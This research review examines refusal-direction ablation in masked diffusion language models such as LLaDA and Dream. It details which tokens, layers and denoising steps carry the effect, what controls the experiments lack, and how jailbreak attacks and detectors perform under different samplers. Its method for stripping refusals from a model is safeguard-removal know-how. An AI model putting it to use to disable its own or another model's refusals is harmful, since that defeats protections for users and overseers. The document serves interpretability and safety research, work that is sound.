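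The random vectors did not simply break the models. At the strength used for Llama-3.1, accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell by less than 1%, and the language model judging the responses was instructed to count nonsense as safe.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that decomposes activations into many candidate concepts, each with its own direction. One feature, labeled "modal verbs", made Llama-3.1 comply with 35 of the 100 requests. The harmful features had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction, so accidental alignment with it does not explain their effect.

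LLaDA's result is unlikely to be the effect of an arbitrary direction, because it is so large. Llama Guard 2 labelled 81 to 84 of LLaDA's 100 responses harmful, whereas an average random direction produced about 4 or 5 harmful responses in Llama-3.1, and even the "modal verbs" feature produced only 35. The two papers used different judges, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap. However, it is unknown whether masked diffusion models are as resistant to arbitrary directions as autoregressive models are.

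There is also an important difference between the two operations. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors, while Shnaidman and colleagues removed a component, and removing a random component changes very little. For a random unit vector v in a space of d dimensions, the average of (v·h)² is ‖h‖²/d. LLaDA has d = 4,096, so the typical component along v is

‖h‖ / √4,096 = ‖h‖ / 64

or about 1.6% of the activation's length. The vectors added to Llama-3.1 were as long as 75% of the average activation, which is 48 times as much. Ablation happens at every layer, but after the first one there is little left to remove except what each new layer writes along v. So ablating a random direction would probably leave LLaDA's refusals almost intact.

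A random vector is therefore an easy control to pass, and a harder one would be more informative. Activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions, and a difference in means may lie along a direction where they are unusually large. Ablating that direction could remove much more than 1.6% of an activation, and the damage might come from the amount removed rather than from any connection with refusal.

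A fairer comparison would run the whole procedure on two sets of harmless prompts that differ in topic. It should also use the same number of candidates and the same 32 validation prompts, because the best of 160 irrelevant vectors will do better than an average one. If ablating the selected vector did not change LLaDA's refusals on the JailbreakBench test, the original effect would be specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts.

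Studies of autoregressive models have used similar controls. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares its refusal directions with random unit vectors and with random bundles of sparse-autoencoder features. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) ablates three types of direction at 12 layers of Qwen3-8B and at five strengths to test whether a drop in refusals is specific to a direction for politically sensitive topics or would result from any disturbance to the activations.

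Vectors for real concepts can be more disruptive than random noise, which is another reason to test them. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), a vector meant to make models produce JSON, a data format, lowered their refusal rates. A vector for general compliance with requests lowered them further, though in Llama-2 7B only from 90% to 83%.

Random-direction controls are practical in diffusion models. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) added directions to the response tokens of DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for code, at every denoising step, and compared a direction associated with correct answers against random ones. One sweep used ten random directions.

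The missing control matters more for MMaDA than for the other two models. MMaDA's guard safety rate fell by 19 to 25 points, less than the change the "modal verbs" feature caused in Llama-3.1, so a generic disturbance is harder to rule out as the explanation.

### Ability and coherence

Shnaidman and colleagues do not report testing whether removing the direction harms the model's other abilities. Another version of the paper lists capability evaluations among its contributions, but its results cover only refusal, safety and how ablation shifts the representations of prompts. That version's conclusion leaves the effect on output quality to future work.

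Arditi and colleagues found small losses on most benchmarks, and LLaDA's may be small too. But the effect on performance varies considerably. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites a comparison of ablation tools in which the change in accuracy on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K ranged from +1.5 to −18.8 points. It also cites a recurrent model that produced nonsense after plain ablation.

The selection procedure gives no reassurance, since it included no check on harmless prompts. When *From Latents to Wires* (2026) applied Arditi and colleagues' harmless-prompt conditions to two autoregressive models, only five candidates qualified for Qwen and three for GLM. The study fitted its directions to only five or six refusal prompts per model, so these counts are weak evidence about LLaDA. But they show that the conditions can eliminate most candidates, and the vectors Shnaidman and colleagues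 selected might not have passed.

In a masked diffusion model, ablation could change both the words the model chooses and the order in which it fills them in, because it changes the activations behind the model's confidence in its predictions. A bad choice at an early step would remain in the text for all later steps. Benchmarks of ablated autoregressive models can't measure this effect.

Coherence is separate from ability, because a response can be fluent and useless. In one example, Shnaidman and colleagues asked the ablated LLaDA-1.5 how to steal health records from a hospital database. The model didn't refuse, but instead of answering, it gave numbered steps about where in a room to put a small fire alarm.

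The two rates don't measure how common such responses are. Llama Guard's usual template includes the user's request, so the classifier might label a muddled response unsafe because the request was plainly harmful. Some of the 84 LLaDA responses counted as harmful could therefore be of no help to anyone. A second judge that scored whether each response carried out the request would settle this, and would also clarify what happened in the 16 responses that were safe but contained no refusal phrase.

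Incoherent responses can distort a measure of safety, as Korznikov and colleagues' results on Falcon3 7B show. On a single test request, harmful compliance rose to a peak of 3% as they increased the strength of the random vectors, then fell because the responses had turned into nonsense, which they counted as safe. Judged only by its compliance rate at the highest strength, the model would have seemed robust.

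Both gaps limit how the finding can be interpreted, but neither casts much doubt on the finding itself, that ablation stops LLaDA's refusals. If ablation also made the model worse at arithmetic or at following harmless instructions, the vector would carry something more general than refusal, and "refusal direction" would be too narrow a name for it.

### The search for a replication

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the ablation experiment on a masked diffusion model. The closest is another experiment by Shnaidman and colleagues, on LLaDA with 64 requests from HarmBench. They averaged over all prompt tokens to get a separate vector for each layer, then ablated each layer's own vector at all positions. Keyword refusals fell from about 88% to zero and the guard safety rate from 97% to 30%.

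The effect on LLaDA also holds with different test prompts and a different recipe. However, the experiment used a different vector at each layer, so it is stronger evidence for the difference-in-means method than for a single direction. Comparing its 30% with the 16% from the main experiment doesn't show which recipe is better, because the test prompts differ.

Other groups have steered diffusion models for different purposes. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) reviews their methods, including ones based on sparse autoencoders and on optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to turn one distribution into another. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses sparse-autoencoder features to control sentiment, topic and style. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) addresses safety by pushing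 masked positions towards safe responses, but it doesn't test whether removing a direction stops refusals.

A replication would be easiest to arrange on Dream, since other steering methods already run on it. *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* treats ablation as a special case of a broader family of transformations and tests that family on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream. Its main result is an improvement of 6.5 to 11.9 points in how accurately the models follow instructions. This shows that intervening on activations can change Dream's behaviour, which a refusal direction would require, but it does not establish that Dream has such a direction.

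In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced the probabilities of refusal tokens in LLaDA and Dream as the models responded to harmful prompts, then changed which tokens the models commit early. They intervened on token choice, so their results don't show whether a direction in the residual stream controls the refusals.

There seems to be no published ablation of refusal in the much larger LLaDA2.0 or in DiffusionGemma, a newer diffusion language model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes DiffusionGemma's architecture as mostly that of a standard transformer and says many standard interpretability tools should work on it, but leaves applying them to future work. The one tool it reports trying is the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output. The lens did not work well at the intermediate layers between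 denoising steps. Ablation doesn't depend on reading activations this way, so this result is not evidence against a refusal direction in DiffusionGemma.

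## Which tokens and layers carry the effect

The main experiment ablated LLaDA's vector at every layer and position at once, so it shows that the vector matters but not where. Shnaidman and colleagues narrowed this down with two more experiments on LLaDA. Both used the best vector from the main experiment, which came from a post-instruction token at layer 23, and kept the same prompts and sampling settings. The team reports the results in a chart and in words, without exact figures, so only the large differences are strong evidence.

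### Prompt positions and response positions

In the first experiment, ablating the direction only at prompt positions clearly lowered both the keyword refusal rate and the guard safety rate, while ablating it only at response positions changed almost nothing. Ablating it at both had the largest effect, but ablation at prompt positions alone accounted for most of that.

LLaDA turns the activations at response positions into words, so the information that makes it write "I'm sorry" has to reach those positions. If erasing v there doesn't stop the refusal, that information probably lies along other directions by the time it arrives.

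Attention makes this possible. A response position doesn't receive a copy of a prompt position's activation h. Leaving aside normalisation and the attention weights, it receives Wh, where W is a matrix that the model learned in training. Write h as a v + u, where a is the component along v and u is everything else. Then

W h = a (W v) + W u

Ablating v at the prompt sets a to zero, so the first term disappears from everything the response positions receive. Ablating v at the response removes only the part of a (W v) that lies along v. If W v pointed in a random direction, that part would typically be about 1/64 of the length of a (W v).

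In the other version of the paper, response-only ablation stopped the stock refusals but often left the response empty. That experiment used a separate vector for each layer, which may explain why the results differ. The guard safety rate barely changed in either version, so editing the response alone produced few harmful answers from LLaDA.

Response positions carry information about whether a request is harmful even while the response is still fully masked. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, trained linear classifiers on 2,048 requests, half of them harmful. One classifier used the average final-layer activation over the prompt, and the other used the average over the response positions. They then blocked every request that a classifier flagged while the response was fully masked. Across nine sets of harmful prompts, the undefended LLaDA gave harmful answers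 63% of the time on average, and either classifier reduced this to between 11% and 12%. Against DIJA, an attack that mixes masks into the prompt text, the response classifier cut the success rate from 97% to 6%, while the prompt classifier cut it only to 63%.

The classifier result rules out one interpretation of the ablation result, that LLaDA's response positions contain no information about harm. It doesn't show that LLaDA refuses because of that information, since a classifier can detect information that the model never uses.

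A better test of the response positions would ablate a vector measured at those positions. *HARC* (2026) builds such vectors for two autoregressive models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with separate harmfulness and refusal directions at prompt and response positions. In LLaDA, ablating a vector taken from the response at only the response positions might stop refusals, even though ablating the prompt's vector there did not.

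### Ranges of layers

The second experiment ablated the layer-23 vector at all positions but only in some layers. Ablation in layers 1–8 or 1–16 left refusals close to their normal level. Ablation in layers 9–24 or 9–32 produced most of the full effect. Ablation in layers 25–32 was much less effective, and ablation in layer 23 alone partly reduced refusals.

A toy model shows how this pattern could arise. Suppose each of layers 17 to 24 adds one unit along v at a prompt position. The component along v is then 1 at the start of layer 18, 2 at the start of layer 19, and so on up to 8 at the start of layer 25. Suppose also that response positions add up the components from each of those layers, and that a larger total makes refusal more likely. Without ablation, the total is 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36.

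| Layers ablated | Collected in the toy model | Reported effect in LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 36 | Minimal |
| 1–16 | 36 | Minimal |
| 25–32 | 28 | Much weaker than for 9–24 |
| 23 only | 18 | Partial |
| 9–24 | 1 | Most of the full effect |
| 9–32 | 0 | Most of the full effect |

Ablating the direction in layers 1–16 is too early because later layers write the signal, and ablating it in layers 25–32 is too late because the response positions have already collected most of the signal by then. When the direction is ablated only at layer 23, the response positions collect 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 before that layer, nothing at it, and then 1 and 2 from what layers 23 and 24 add back.

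The toy model's numbers are invented to fit, and other schemes would fit too. The experiment itself shows only that the ablation has to cover at least part of layers 17–24, since layers 1–16 failed and layers 9–24 worked. The team reports no result for layers 17–24 alone, so it is unclear whether layers 9–16 add anything.

Layers 1–16 might still do something that refusal depends on, even though removing the vector there had a weak effect. The vector came from layer 23, and LLaDA may represent the same contrast along a different direction at layer 5, in which case removing the layer-23 vector there would miss it. The experiment with a separate vector for each layer partly addresses this problem, since the middle layers still had the strongest effect when the team ablated only one layer at a time. Within a layer, intervening on the residual stream just after the MLP had added its output worked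 best.

### A mechanism that fits, and what nobody has traced

Together, the two experiments suggest that by the middle layers, LLaDA has encoded at the prompt positions that the request is one to refuse. In the middle and later layers, the response positions appear to attend to the prompt and use this information to produce the words of a refusal.

Two papers on attention in diffusion models are compatible with this, though neither studies refusal. *d²Cache* found that attention concentrates on a small subset of tokens, especially prompt tokens and those the model has already filled in. *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that shallow layers attend to tokens that provide structure, while deeper layers increasingly attend to tokens that carry meaning. It also found that the positions that receive the most attention can change between denoising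 steps, so information may not take the same route from prompt to response at every step.

This account of the route is still a guess, because Shnaidman and colleagues did not identify any attention heads or trace any path between them. The results also fit another account, in which the prompt positions represent only that the request is harmful, and the model computes whether to refuse at the response positions. Prompt-only ablation would still stop refusals, because that computation would start from a request no longer represented as harmful. Response-only ablation of v would still do little if the decision lay along some other direction.

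*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) traces a path from detection heads, which respond to harmful content, to refusal heads, which write along the refusal direction. It ran six language models on pairs of harmful and neutral prompts and swapped only the detection heads' output between the two runs. In five of the six, putting the neutral output into the harmful run lowered the refusal heads' contribution, and the reverse swap raised it. One swap accounted for 20–35% of the gap between the runs and the other for 39–71%, leaving much of the gap unexplained.

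No comparable work on refusal in LLaDA seems to exist. A simple experiment would block attention from response positions to prompt positions in layers 17–24 and change nothing else. A more precise one would swap the outputs of individual heads between two runs, at a fixed denoising step so that both runs had the same response so far.

### The prompt changes while LLaDA writes

In an autoregressive model, the prompt needs to be ablated only once, because every later token uses the cached result. LLaDA's standard sampler recomputes the prompt at every denoising step, so Shnaidman and colleagues repeat the ablation each time. If they had edited the prompt only at the first step, the ablated component would have returned at the second, and the edit would have affected later steps only through the words committed at the first.

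This holds even when LLaDA generates in blocks. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) points out that a model with full attention can use a block-wise sampler, which restricts the order in which positions are filled but not what each position can attend to. The prompt tokens still attend to the whole response.

Hazimeh and colleagues trained a second prompt classifier on activations from a pass that included the masked response. Attacks had an average success rate of 18% against this classifier, compared with 11% against the one based on the prompt alone. For DIJA, the rates were 86% and 63%. Even blank response positions therefore seem to disturb the signal at the prompt, though differences in how the team trained the two classifiers might account for part of the gap. The result also mildly supports measuring the refusal direction on the prompt alone.

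The prompt's features hardly change from one step to the next, however. *dLLM-Cache* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to speed up LLaDA and Dream by storing those features and refreshing them only at long intervals. With this method, LLaDA's score on GSM8K went from 77.5 to 78.5, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder general-knowledge test, went from 36.4 to 36.1. These scores show that LLaDA can do without recomputing the prompt's features at every step, although neither benchmark tests refusal.

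### What should differ when the prompt is cached

Some caching methods change only the sampler. For LLaDA, *DyLLM* (2026) lists refresh intervals of 50 to 100 steps for Liu and colleagues' method, depending on the benchmark. With an interval of 100, the sampler would compute the prompt only once for a 64-step response. One variant of *dKV-Cache* never recomputes the prompt's keys and values.

Under such a sampler, ablating the direction at prompt positions in the first step should work about as well as ablating it there at every step, because the cache retains the edited activations. These activations are also computed while the response is still blank. If LLaDA's refusals depend partly on how the response so far affects activations at prompt positions, caching should weaken them even without ablation. Otherwise, caching should not change the refusal rate.

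Other models change the attention mask. *MAGE* (2026) lists Fast-dLLM v2, SDAR and LLaDA2.0 among the models that can cache completed blocks exactly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the usual mask, which is bidirectional within each block and causal across blocks. A prompt in earlier blocks can't attend to the response, so its activations stay fixed, as in an autoregressive model. *LoSA* (2026) likewise notes that the stored keys and values of completed blocks stay constant while the model updates those of the current block.

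For these models, a forward pass over the prompt alone can reproduce the state during generation, provided that no block mixes prompt and response. This would remove the mismatch in the extraction procedure. If the account above is right, prompt-only ablation should still stop most refusals, because response positions still attend to the prompt. If it stopped few of them, that would suggest that the effect in LLaDA depends on information flowing from the response to the prompt.

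Block-wise attention should weaken the pre-instruction vectors most. LLaDA's template has six tokens before the instruction. If a model used that template with blocks of four tokens, the length that *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* uses for SDAR, the first four template tokens would fill the first block. That block can't attend to anything later, so its activations would be the same for every prompt and the difference in means would be exactly zero. The other two template tokens could attend only to the first two tokens of the instruction, such as "How to". With blocks of 32 tokens, all six could attend to the first 26 tokens of the instruction, which is enough to cover many harmful requests.

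*DiCALM* (2026) uses bidirectional attention only in the block the model is currently writing, and causal attention over everything before it. As in Llama 3, tokens before the instruction could not supply a vector, because they cannot attend to the instruction.

Nobody appears to have published any of these tests, on a cached sampler or on a block-causal model. The cached-sampler test would be easy to run, since it needs only LLaDA, the existing vector and a different sampler. *MAGE* notes that most block-causal models started as autoregressive models, so any difference from LLaDA could come from that origin rather than from the mask.

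### Layers in Llama-3.1-8B

A 2026 replication of the original autoregressive experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, concluded that refusal is spread redundantly across the layers. The experiment compared three kinds of ablation on 100 JailbreakBench requests. Removing layer 12's vector at all 32 layers stopped refusals on 97 requests. Removing each layer's own vector also stopped them on 97, and doing so at every layer except 12 stopped them on 98. Keyword matching identified the refusals, and it miscounted some of the remaining answers as refusals, such as one containing the phrase "cannot be overstated".

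Layer 12 had the strongest effect when the replication ablated one layer at a time, but leaving it out when ablating the other layers made no difference. This shows that ablation needn't include layer 12. It is weaker evidence of redundancy, because a model with no redundancy could give the same result. For example, if layer 8 alone wrote the whole signal and neighbouring layers had similar vectors, ablation at layer 9 would erase the signal before it reached layer 12.

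In the replication, using layer 12's vector at all 32 layers suppressed refusal openings more strongly than using each layer's own vector, although the keyword counts were practically the same. The log-odds of opening with a refusal, a finer measure than the keyword counts, fell to −3.67 with layer 12's vector but only to about −1 with the layer-specific vectors.

These results are consistent with LLaDA's. In both models, ablating across many layers works, and in LLaDA ablating at the source layer alone works only partly. But the two experiments ablated different sets of layers. The Llama experiment included no ranges comparable to LLaDA's 1–16, 9–24 and 25–32, and the LLaDA experiment did not include ablating every layer except 23. Testing comparable ranges on Llama would show whether its refusals also depend on a limited stretch of layers. Any such stretch might begin earlier than LLaDA's,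 since Llama's best vector comes from layer 12 and LLaDA's from layer 23.

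## At which denoising steps the direction matters

Ablating the direction in the first few denoising steps produces most of the effect on refusal, while ablating it in the last few has little effect. Shnaidman and colleagues found this on LLaDA by ablating the direction at only some steps. At those steps, they ablated it at every layer and token position, as in the main experiment.

### Four schedules

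LLaDA generated its responses in blocks, and the schedules count steps within each block. Every schedule has one setting, k, which the team varied from 1 to the number of steps in a block. The table shows which steps each schedule would ablate with k = 2 and eight steps per block. It also gives each schedule's results in LLaDA.

| Schedule | First block | Later blocks | Effect on LLaDA's guard safety rate |
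|---|---|---|---|
| First k steps | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Largest drop, with each extra step adding less |
| Last k steps | 7, 8 | 7, 8 | Little change until k is large enough to reach early steps |
| One step in every k | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | Intermediate drop, which shrinks as k grows and levels off around k = 5 |
| First k steps, first block only | 1, 2 | None | Close to the first k steps of every block |

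The team reports these results only as curves of the guard safety rate, without exact figures, so the order of the schedules is more certain than the size of the gaps between them.

Comparing the first k steps with the last k best isolates the effect of placement, because both schedules ablate the direction at the same number of steps. The periodic schedule changes both the number of ablated steps and their placement. With eight steps in a block, it ablates the direction at four steps when k = 2 but only two when k = 4, so some of its decline as k increases is due to less ablation.

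### Why committed tokens would produce this pattern

LLaDA doesn't change a token after committing it, which *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calls a defining property of masked diffusion. If a block has 32 positions and eight steps, LLaDA commits about four tokens per step. If ablation covers only the last two steps, about 24 of the 32 tokens are already fixed when it starts. If those tokens spell out most of a refusal, the ablated steps can only fill gaps in it.

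Early ablation also has a lasting effect, since any text the model commits while the direction is missing remains for every later step. The refusal signal returns as soon as ablation stops, because LLaDA processes the prompt again at each step. The remaining tokens then depend on both the restored signal and a partly written answer to a harmful request. Ablating the direction in only the first few steps still made many responses unsafe, so the text already in place must often outweigh the restored signal.

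A toy model shows how far this can go. Suppose each step has a 50% chance of committing a word that settles whether the response refuses or complies, unless an earlier step has already done so. If the direction is missing at that moment, the response complies, and otherwise it refuses. Step t is then the decisive one with probability (1/2)^t, and the chance of compliance is the sum of those probabilities over the ablated steps. For one block of eight steps, rounded to whole percentages:

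| k | First k | Last k | One in every k, from step 1 | One in every k, from step k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | under 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 1% | 66% | 33% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | 53% | 7% |
| 6 | 98% | 25% | 51% | 2% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 50% | under 1% |

The 50% figure is invented, but the trends match the reported ones. The first column shows diminishing returns, the second barely changes until k is large, and the third falls and then levels off.

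Experiments on tokens support the model's main assumption, that an early word can settle the outcome. *DiffuGuard* (2025), a study of safety in diffusion models, found that forcing the word "Sure" into responses raised the success rate of attacks by 76.9%, while forcing in "Sorry" lowered it by 24.3%. Against jailbreak prompts, inserting "Sorry" at an earlier step gave better protection. Wang and colleagues found that refusal signals in LLaDA and Dream concentrate in the early denoising steps and at the start of the response. Their decoding method reduced the success of attacks by committing refusal tokens that persist over those steps.

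None of this proves that late ablation fails because tokens are already committed. LLaDA might stop using the prompt's refusal signal once it has enough of a response to continue. Or the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests might have changed by then, so that v no longer matches it. All three explanations predict that late ablation has a weak effect on the final response.

To separate these explanations, one could give LLaDA a half-written response that neither refuses nor complies, then compare its predictions at the remaining masks with and without ablating v. If ablation made refusal words less likely there, v would still affect refusal at that stage, and the tokens already committed would be the best explanation for why ablation fails in ordinary responses. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

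### Does the periodic schedule always include the first step?

Shnaidman and colleagues describe the schedule as one ablated step in every k but don't say at which step the count starts. They conclude from the levelling off around k = 5 that the first step accounts for most of the impact. That conclusion requires every version of the schedule to include step 1, so every version almost certainly does.

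If the count started at step k instead, the curve would also level off, as the last column of the toy table shows, but with hardly any effect left. The team reports an intermediate effect, which fits a start at step 1. Their pseudocode also numbers the denoising steps from 0, and programmers usually implement "every k steps" by acting when the step number is divisible by k, which includes step 0, the first step.

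The exact figures would show whether the periodic ablation starts at step 1 or step k. When k equals the number of steps in a block, it affects only one step. If it starts at step 1, that is the first step, and the periodic curve must end where the first-k curve begins; if it starts at step k, that is the last step, and the curve must end where the last-k curve begins.

Even if the sparse periodic schedule includes step 1, that step accounts for most of the impact only under that schedule. It can't account for nearly all of the effect of full ablation, because ablating more steps after the first lowered the safety rate further.

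### The first block

Ablating the direction during the first few steps of the first block alone worked about as well as ablating it during the first few steps of every block. Commitment explains this too, because the first block normally contains the opening of the reply, and later blocks continue from an opening that already complies.

Llama Guard 2 labels the whole response, so a harmful first block is probably enough for an unsafe label even if the second block turns into a warning or a refusal. The result therefore shows that ablating the direction in the first block is usually enough to produce something unsafe, but not that LLaDA keeps complying to the end. Scoring each block separately would show whether it does. Ablating the direction in every block except the first would also help, but none of the four schedules does this.

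### Measuring refusal at every step

The schedules show when an intervention changes the outcome, but not how the model's internal state develops without one. Rahimi and colleagues (ICML 2026) studied that development by reducing the state at each step to a single number between 0 (resembles refusal) and 1 (resembles compliance).

To compute it at step t, take the last-layer activations of the tokens generated so far and average them into one vector, φ_t. Do the same for 400 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 400 harmless ones from Alpaca, which gives two reference averages for that step, μ_t(harmful) and μ_t(harmless). The distance from φ_t to each reference is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

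d_t(harmful) = 1 − cos(φ_t, μ_t(harmful))

d_t(harmless) = 1 − cos(φ_t, μ_t(harmless))

The signal compares the two distances:

σ_t = sigmoid( [log(d_t(harmful) + ε) − log(d_t(harmless) + ε)] / τ )

Here sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and τ is 0.1. (The paper's appendix prints the difference of logarithms with the opposite sign, which would turn the scale upside down. The version here agrees with the stated meaning of 0 and 1.)

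Ignoring ε, the formula simplifies to

σ_t = 1 / (1 + [d_t(harmless) / d_t(harmful)]^10)

The power of ten makes the signal very sensitive to small differences between the two distances. If the distance is 0.22 to the harmful average and 0.20 to the harmless one, σ_t is 0.72. If one distance is twice the other, σ_t is within 0.001 of 0 or 1.

Rahimi and colleagues calculated this signal over 32 steps and used it to detect successful jailbreaks. They trained a small network to reproduce the signals of 1,200 harmless prompts and treated a large reproduction error as a warning. AUROC, a measure of how well such a detector works, is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen jailbroken response a higher warning score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

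Averaged over six models, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.920 with the full last-layer signal, but only 0.584 with activations from the first step. The average hides a difference between the two kinds of model:

| Model | Kind | First step only | Full last-layer signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Diffusion | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Diffusion | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Dream | Diffusion | 0.44 | 0.89 |
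| Llama-3 | Autoregressive | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 | Autoregressive | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Gemma | Autoregressive | 0.77 | 0.85 |

All the above-chance detection at the first step came from the autoregressive models. In the diffusion models, it was slightly worse than guessing.

Scores also depended on the layer, averaging 0.566 for signals from the first layer and 0.864 for signals from a middle layer. In LLaDA, the middle-layer signal scored 0.80, less than the 0.85 that the team got from the text alone. The last layer is close to the words the model is about to produce, so part of its advantage may come from the harmful text itself.

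### Why early steps can matter more than they reveal

In LLaDA, ablation matters most at the first steps, yet the detector can't identify harmful responses from first-step activations. The two studies' results don't necessarily conflict, because the ablation worked mainly through prompt positions and the middle-to-late layers, while the detector used generated tokens at the last layer.

The tasks also differ, and this alone could explain the results. Shnaidman and colleagues took plain harmful requests, which LLaDA normally refuses, and made it comply. Rahimi and colleagues compared harmless responses with jailbroken ones, where the model had already failed to refuse. Suppose the component along v at the first step averages 5 for plain harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, and that a jailbreak works by disguising the request so that the component stays at 1. Ablation would then have a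 large effect on plain requests because it removes the difference between 5 and 1, but the detector would do poorly because jailbroken and harmless responses both have a component of 1. We would therefore expect poor detection at the first step if the direction controlled refusal and the jailbreak had bypassed it.

The detector is also at a disadvantage with a single step because one measurement can't show whether a signal is fluctuating. In examples from all six models, the signal stayed nearly constant during refusals and harmless answers but fluctuated during jailbroken responses. The comparison between 0.584 and 0.920 is between one step and many, so it doesn't establish that the useful information is in the late steps. To establish that, the team would have needed to test the last step alone, or compare the first eight steps with the last eight.

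Hazimeh and colleagues' response classifier blocked most attacks while the response was still completely masked, which suggests that the first step contains more information than Rahimi and colleagues' detector could use. But Hazimeh and colleagues trained on both harmful and harmless requests and used the whole vector, whereas Rahimi and colleagues trained only on harmless prompts and reduced the vector to one number.

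### What "revision" means in a masked diffusion model

Rahimi and colleagues also report that diffusion models often replace harmful text with harmless text during denoising. They had a language model judge whether the intermediate text at each step was harmful. Among the LLaDA responses that were harmful at some step, 81% became harmless at some later step and 63% ended harmless. The figures were 92% and 65% for LLaDA-1.5, and 96% and 73% for Dream.

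If this meant that the models replaced committed tokens, it would undermine the explanation of the four schedules. But the paper's own description of the sampler, in which committed tokens stay fixed, rules that out. Only the tentative predictions at masked positions can change. The formal argument in the paper's appendix assumes something else, that a step can alter any small set of tokens, including earlier ones. A sampler of that kind could undo a commitment, but it isn't the one the paper defines. (The ICML abstract calls the work an empirical study, where the preprint had called it an analytical framework.)

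Text can stop being harmful without any change to a committed token. The model can guess harmful words at masked positions and make different guesses later. It can also make a committed fragment harmless by filling in the words around it. For example, LLaDA might commit "build a bomb" first and later complete the sentence as "I can't explain how to build a bomb". The paper does not make clear how many of the recoveries were of each kind.

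*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) describes the same pattern in LLaDA-1.5, where permissive fragments appear early under attack and later steps often correct them. It estimates how far the model is from a safe response at each step by sampling completions. This distance shrank during denoising for most attacks but stayed large for the ReNeLLM attack. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* also tracks the harmfulness of tokens over the first generation block.

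The model's early predictions can be unstable, but any it commits to are permanent. A late intervention can still influence tentative predictions, though few are left by then.

### The same weights with a different sampler

LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 can also write from left to right, so Rahimi and colleagues could change the sampler without changing the weights. They tested both models under five kinds of jailbreak attack. The table gives the change in percentage points when they switched from left-to-right sampling to diffusion.

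| Attack | LLaDA: more refusals | LLaDA: fewer successful attacks | LLaDA-1.5: more refusals | LLaDA-1.5: fewer successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 14 | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| Flip Attack | 33 | 36 | 38 | 60 |
| PAIR | 6.9 | 4.6 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Refusal suppression | 55 | 26 | 52 | 20 |
| Random search | 21 | 16 | 19 | 8 |

Diffusion sampling was at least as safe as left-to-right sampling in every comparison, and usually much safer. Flip Attack succeeded 17% of the time against LLaDA-1.5 under diffusion sampling, compared with an inferred rate of about 77% under left-to-right sampling.

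These results support the idea that it matters which tokens the sampler commits first. If both samplers start with a fully masked response, their first forward pass is identical, including the component along v, but they differ in which predictions they keep. A left-to-right sampler has to commit the first word even if the model's confidence in it is low, while LLaDA's usual sampler can start wherever confidence is highest. The same internal tendency to refuse may therefore lead to different responses.

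The experiment doesn't show that diffusion models are generally safer than autoregressive ones, because LLaDA learned to fill in masks in any order and may be less suited to writing left to right. The team also didn't ablate the refusal direction under either sampler, which would show whether the first steps matter most because of the order in which LLaDA commits tokens. The advantage of early ablation might be even greater under left-to-right sampling, where the opening words always come first.

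### When other attributes become fixed

Properties of a response other than refusal can also settle early. *Steering Without Breaking* examined when topic, sentiment and style emerge in four diffusion models: MDLM and SEDD (124 million parameters each), LLaDA and Dream. It trained sparse autoencoders on activations from many masking ratios and picked out features that distinguish, for example, positive from negative film reviews. It then measured how strongly those features were active at each step of generation.

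The study divided the denoising process into eight equal parts and measured the share of these features' total growth that occurred in each. Even growth would put 12.5% in each part. In the deepest layer examined in LLaDA, about 72% of the growth for sentiment came in the first eighth, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In MDLM, topic developed earlier than sentiment, reaching half of its growth by 2% of the way through denoising, while sentiment took until 23%.

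In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter, at every layer. The study attributes this to Dream's origin as an autoregressive model. This suggests that early ablation of refusal might be less dominant in Dream than in LLaDA. But Wang and colleagues found that refusal signals in Dream concentrate in the early steps. The two findings are compatible if refusal behaves differently from topic and sentiment, or if token probabilities settle before the features do. Running the four schedules on Dream would directly test whether early ablation is less dominant there.

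A feature's growth at a given step doesn't show that the model uses the feature then, so *Steering Without Breaking* also compared two ways of steering. One kept the strength constant, and the other made it proportional to the feature's growth in each part of denoising, with full strength where growth was greatest. For LLaDA's sentiment features, the first eighth had 72% of the growth and got full strength, so no other eighth could get more than 39% (0.28/0.72).

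Matching the timing mainly helped preserve text quality. When the two schedules gave equal control, the adaptive one produced better text in 82.2% of comparisons, but at equal quality it gave stronger control in only 46.7%. On single attributes in LLaDA, constant steering scored 95.0% on control and 2.56 on a five-point fluency scale, while the adaptive schedule scored 84.8% and 2.97. Fluency without steering was 3.56.

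This is a practical reason to repeat the refusal schedules and measure response quality. If the first few steps provide most of the effect, ablating the direction only at those steps might do less damage to the rest of the response. But *Steering Without Breaking* added feature shifts to the activations rather than removing a component, and it did not study refusal, so the benefit might not carry over.

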